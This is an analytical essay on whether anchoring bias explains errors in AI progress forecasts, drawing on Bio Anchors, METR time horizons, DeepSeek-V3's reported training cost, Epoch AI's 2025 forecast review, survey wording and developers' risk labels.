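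For a fairer test, the analyst can take the old forecast, remove the dates that have passed, and compare the recalculated median with the forecaster's latest one. In the example, a forecaster who gave a median of January 2032 in January 2027 would have moved it by a year, but only half of that would be a revision. The other half would come from removing the dates that had passed. If the revisions kept going in the same direction, they would suggest under-reaction. This test needs the whole distribution of dates, so three medians aren't enough.

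A date that moves earlier is more informative, because the revision must be larger than the drift. Even an unchanged date means the forecaster now expects faster progress than before. In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, although its second-quarter update changed them only slightly. Repeated moves in one direction could again indicate under-reaction, but the group also changed its methods and the question it was answering.

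Its model originally used time horizons to forecast the "automated coder", a coding AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The update added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The group also decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Some members had already assumed this, but the group had implied in its documentation that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other delays. The new dates therefore aren't simply revisions of the old ones.

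The update also shows how an existing view might influence a new estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and became somewhat more confident when all three methods gave him about the same date. But the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and one had looked at a simple model's results before setting his inputs. Because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

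### Anchoring on a rate of growth

When a forecast assumes exponential growth, an error in the growth rate usually matters more than an error in the starting level. Kokotajlo's simplest model assumes that the gain in coding speed from AI, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. He estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would require a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Halving the starting gain would add 5 months to the wait, while a doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 would add 21 months.

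The best-known AI forecast of 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, was wrong mainly because of an error in a growth rate. The name refers to biological reference points, such as the computing power of the brain, not to anchoring bias. Cotra estimated how much computation would be needed to train an AI as capable as a person and how quickly developers would get it. Her central dates were in the 2050s, which now seem implausibly late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

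Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. A later estimate from Epoch AI's data is 200%, a threefold improvement. Over five years, these rates lead to a 65-fold difference in efficiency. Together with smaller errors, this underestimate meant that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Growth by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance the forecast had to cover, takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the later estimate.

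Cotra's estimate is not an obvious case of anchoring, although she wrote that she used the results of earlier studies as "anchoring points". Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months, which corresponds to progress of 68% a year. Cotra thought this probably overstated progress on a broader task, because researchers had been able to optimize directly for a narrow benchmark. Her own estimate of 30% a year, or halving every 32 months, was far below that figure, but she had adjusted in the wrong direction. If she had kept the 68%, her error would have been about a third smaller on a logarithmic scale.

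Most of the remaining error came from the evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's task was easy, so researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Cotra's other source gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Progress of 200% a year means halving every 7.6 months, so no weighting of the two sources would have produced that rate.

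Anchoring better explains why Cotra's forecast was so narrow. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values and was therefore overconfident. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, but she didn't widen the range of dates enough to account for this.

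METR's first estimate, that time horizons double every 7 months, may similarly influence current forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and that the 7-month trend fully returns in 2027. From a time horizon of 12 hours, two years of growth would lead to 129 hours with a 7-month doubling time and 768 hours with a 4-month one. Expecting a return to the older rate is reasonable if the faster growth had a temporary cause, such as a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that developers can't sustain. A forecaster who treated 7 months as normal only because METR published it first would be anchoring.

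### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

A first figure can mislead people even when it is correct. In a December 2024 document, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same document that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

An outsider could check that the figure was plausible for the final run. DeepSeek reported that the model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this total by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a third of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

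Many people nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the cost of catching up with the leading American developers. The number was easier to remember than the exclusion. In late January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Anchoring alone can't explain the fall, because R1 was a strong model, its app had become very popular, and investors had good reason to wonder whether AI developers would need fewer chips.

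The more basic mistake was to compare the price of one training run with other companies' total budgets. Anchoring would occur if someone then learned about the exclusions and only doubled the figure, to $11 million. Calculating the costs separately avoids this. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. If the final run took a tenth of all the computation used to develop the model, the whole effort would have cost $56 million at DeepSeek's rental price, before salaries. The tenth is invented, but choosing a fraction requires the analyst to think about the experiments the published figure leaves out, instead of adding a margin to that figure.

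### How much researchers expected AI to speed up research

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled surprised many researchers. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Zvi argues that anyone who greatly changed their view because of the report must have made a mistake before it. Nordhaus's reasoning implies that a large revision isn't a mistake if it follows from new evidence. Zvi's argument is stronger for people who ignored evidence that was already public. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, and people who ignored it under-reacted.

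Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI progress doesn't look like a small adjustment from an earlier figure. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that at the start of April, AI tools were as valuable to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. He therefore estimated that AI sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.15 or 1.2.

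Greenblatt also gave a reason for using a lower figure than many engineers would. People tend to ask how long their present work would take without AI, and the answer might be 3 to 20 times as long. But they now take on more of the tasks where AI helps most, and some of those tasks are less valuable. He instead asked how much faster a person would have to work to be equally happy without the tools.

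A simple model allows a comparison between his estimate and METR's. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the speed-up in labour. If algorithms account for 70% of overall progress, the model gives the following results.

| Overall speed-up | Required speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|
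| 1.19 times (close to Greenblatt's April estimate) | 1.6 times |
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range for October) | 2.0 times |
| 2 times (METR's central estimate for October) | 5.9 times |

Cotra thinks doubling the pace may require roughly a tenfold speed-up, because useful ideas become harder to find as progress accelerates. If METR's central estimate is right and AI caused most of the acceleration, either Greenblatt's April estimate was much too low or AI became several times as useful within six months. If the low end of METR's range is right, his estimate was nearly correct. The evidence is too imprecise to show how large his error was, let alone how much of it was due to anchoring.

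METR found a possible case of anchoring among its own staff. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's employees reported the smallest increase of any group. METR suspects these employees were thinking of its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

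That could be anchoring on an old result, or it could be good judgement. METR had tentative reasons to think the respondents' figures were too high, so its employees may have been the most accurate group. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

Other researchers changed their minds quickly when they saw contrary evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised its author's forecast for progress in 2026 from a little slower than in 2025 to well above the 2025 pace. He did this after time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check turned out to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected about 4 times. Too little evidence about such tasks seems a better explanation for his original error than reluctance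 to leave the first estimate.

### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

Individual cases may give a distorted picture, because people notice forecasts that failed badly. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made before anyone knew which would fail. The last column of the table shows the change predicted by the median forecast as a percentage of the actual change. If people had stayed too close to the scores at the time of forecasting, these percentages would all be well below 100%.

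| Benchmark | Latest score given | Median forecast | Result | Share of the change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

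In the classic anchoring experiments, anchors pulled estimates 36% to 47% of the way toward them. If these forecasters would otherwise have been right, a pull of that size toward the current score would have led them to predict 53% to 64% of the actual change. Only the Cybench forecast fits that range, and even there the written explanations suggest other causes. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the trend because they expected the benchmark to be hard, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

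The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are good evidence against strong anchoring. The organizers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some forecasters saw a score of 55% instead of 71.7%. Anchoring on the lower score should have reduced their forecasts, but the median forecast was still 7 points too high.

Revenue is a better candidate for anchoring. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to that figure, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest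 came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

Even the 40% isn't clearly evidence of a psychological bias. If a forecaster trusted an outdated figure and did the arithmetic correctly, giving them the right number would fix the forecast. If they stayed near $16 billion after seeing the new figure, that would be anchoring, but the survey didn't test this.

The review contains a small example of a conclusion that stayed the same after the number supporting it was corrected. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and called the 60% forecast fairly close. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error to 12.6 points, but it didn't change the description, and an appendix still gives the old number. The author may not have edited every passage, or may consider 12.6 points close enough.

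The accurate median forecasts also don't show that forecasters in general are free of anchoring. The survey's organizers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who already expect rapid change may be less attached to current scores. However, respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmark scores about as well. Naam raises a separate problem, arguing that benchmark charts mislead forecasters about real work. Someone can forecast a score correctly and still misjudge what it means.

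### Whether a survey's wording anchors its answers

Forecasters can also anchor on the options in a survey. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than people.

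One critic thought this far too ambitious for the slowest option. Metaculus's median forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, although that question is stricter in some respects. Respondents who see such a scenario labelled "slow" may conclude that experts consider it a minimum and raise their own expectations.

A member of the institute replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researchers had tried a version that described current capabilities, but a longer survey can make people answer less carefully. They also asked many questions without scenarios and planned to test how much the wording mattered.

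The reply addresses the complaint that pessimists had no option to choose, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. A respondent can understand that "slow" includes no progress at all and still take the description as a hint about what is normal. To test this, the institute could give a random half of the panel a slow scenario with little change from 2025, then ask everyone the same numerical questions. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the scenario influenced them.

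Critics also found that the institute had misreported the answers. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. But the survey didn't measure that probability, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario can give the same answer as someone who is very unsure. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025, and anyone who had used the 23% as a probability should have withdrawn it.

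Earlier surveys show that wording can greatly change people's estimates, though they don't isolate anchoring. In a 2023 study by the same institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When they were asked to answer in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The examples may have acted as anchors, but the form of the answer had also changed, and very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages. The question also wasn't about an AI system's capability.

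AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in the same year. Those asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a median of 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116. Neither question suggested a date, so the 69-year difference must have another cause.

### Risk levels as first labels

Developers also give their models labels, such as "medium" or "high" risk, that shape what outsiders expect. A label changes only when the underlying estimate crosses a threshold. If a company's threshold is a twofold speed-up, its estimate can rise from 1.2 to 1.9 without any change in the label. Nordhaus's test is therefore of little use for labels, because an outsider who follows only the label will see months of stability and then a sudden change even if the company updated its estimate perfectly throughout.

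Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research had this effect. The public version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. The public version left out this uncertainty, and in November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

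Anchoring on the August label might have delayed that decision, but there are other explanations. Anthropic had invited METR to examine the claim and may have waited for the results. Its models improved in the meantime, and it based its final decision partly on what it expected from future ones. It was also preparing to sell shares, which made an inaccurate statement riskier. We can't tell from the order of events which of these made it reopen the question. Outside criticism alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since in May METR had already questioned the reasoning behind Anthropic's February report.

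New labels are most often assigned when a new model is released. Epoch AI's review included forecasts of whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. For weapons, many forecasters had argued that models couldn't devise novel threats, but they gave too little weight to the other way a model could reach "high", which was by giving people with basic training meaningful help. It isn't very surprising when something with a 30% chance happens, but a label can lead to this kind of error when people look for evidence of its most striking feature and overlook the rest of the definition.

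Developers sometimes change their labels. The survey also asked about persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so that forecast was never resolved. The label disappeared because OpenAI changed its method, so an outsider would have been wrong to take this as a sign of low risk.

Developers also apply labels as a precaution, before they know whether a model has the capability in question. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. The company called the step provisional and said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had passed the relevant threshold.

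An "ASL-3" label is weaker evidence of capability when the developer applies it without a positive test. Suppose an analyst gives a model a 20% chance of having some dangerous capability, and the developer labels every model that has it. If the developer also labels 40% of models that lack it, the label raises the probability to 38%. If stricter tests reduce that share to 5%, the label raises it to 83%. Readers who remember only the label can't tell how much it should change their estimate.

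There seems to be no well-known case of a developer publicly lowering a model's precautionary label after further testing. Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 as well. Newer models are usually more capable, so a precaution that was reasonable for one is usually reasonable for the next, though the repeated label could also reflect anchoring on the first decision. Developers also have little to gain from retesting an old model, because proving that it lacks a capability takes a great deal of work, and most customers may have moved to its successor by the time the work is finished.
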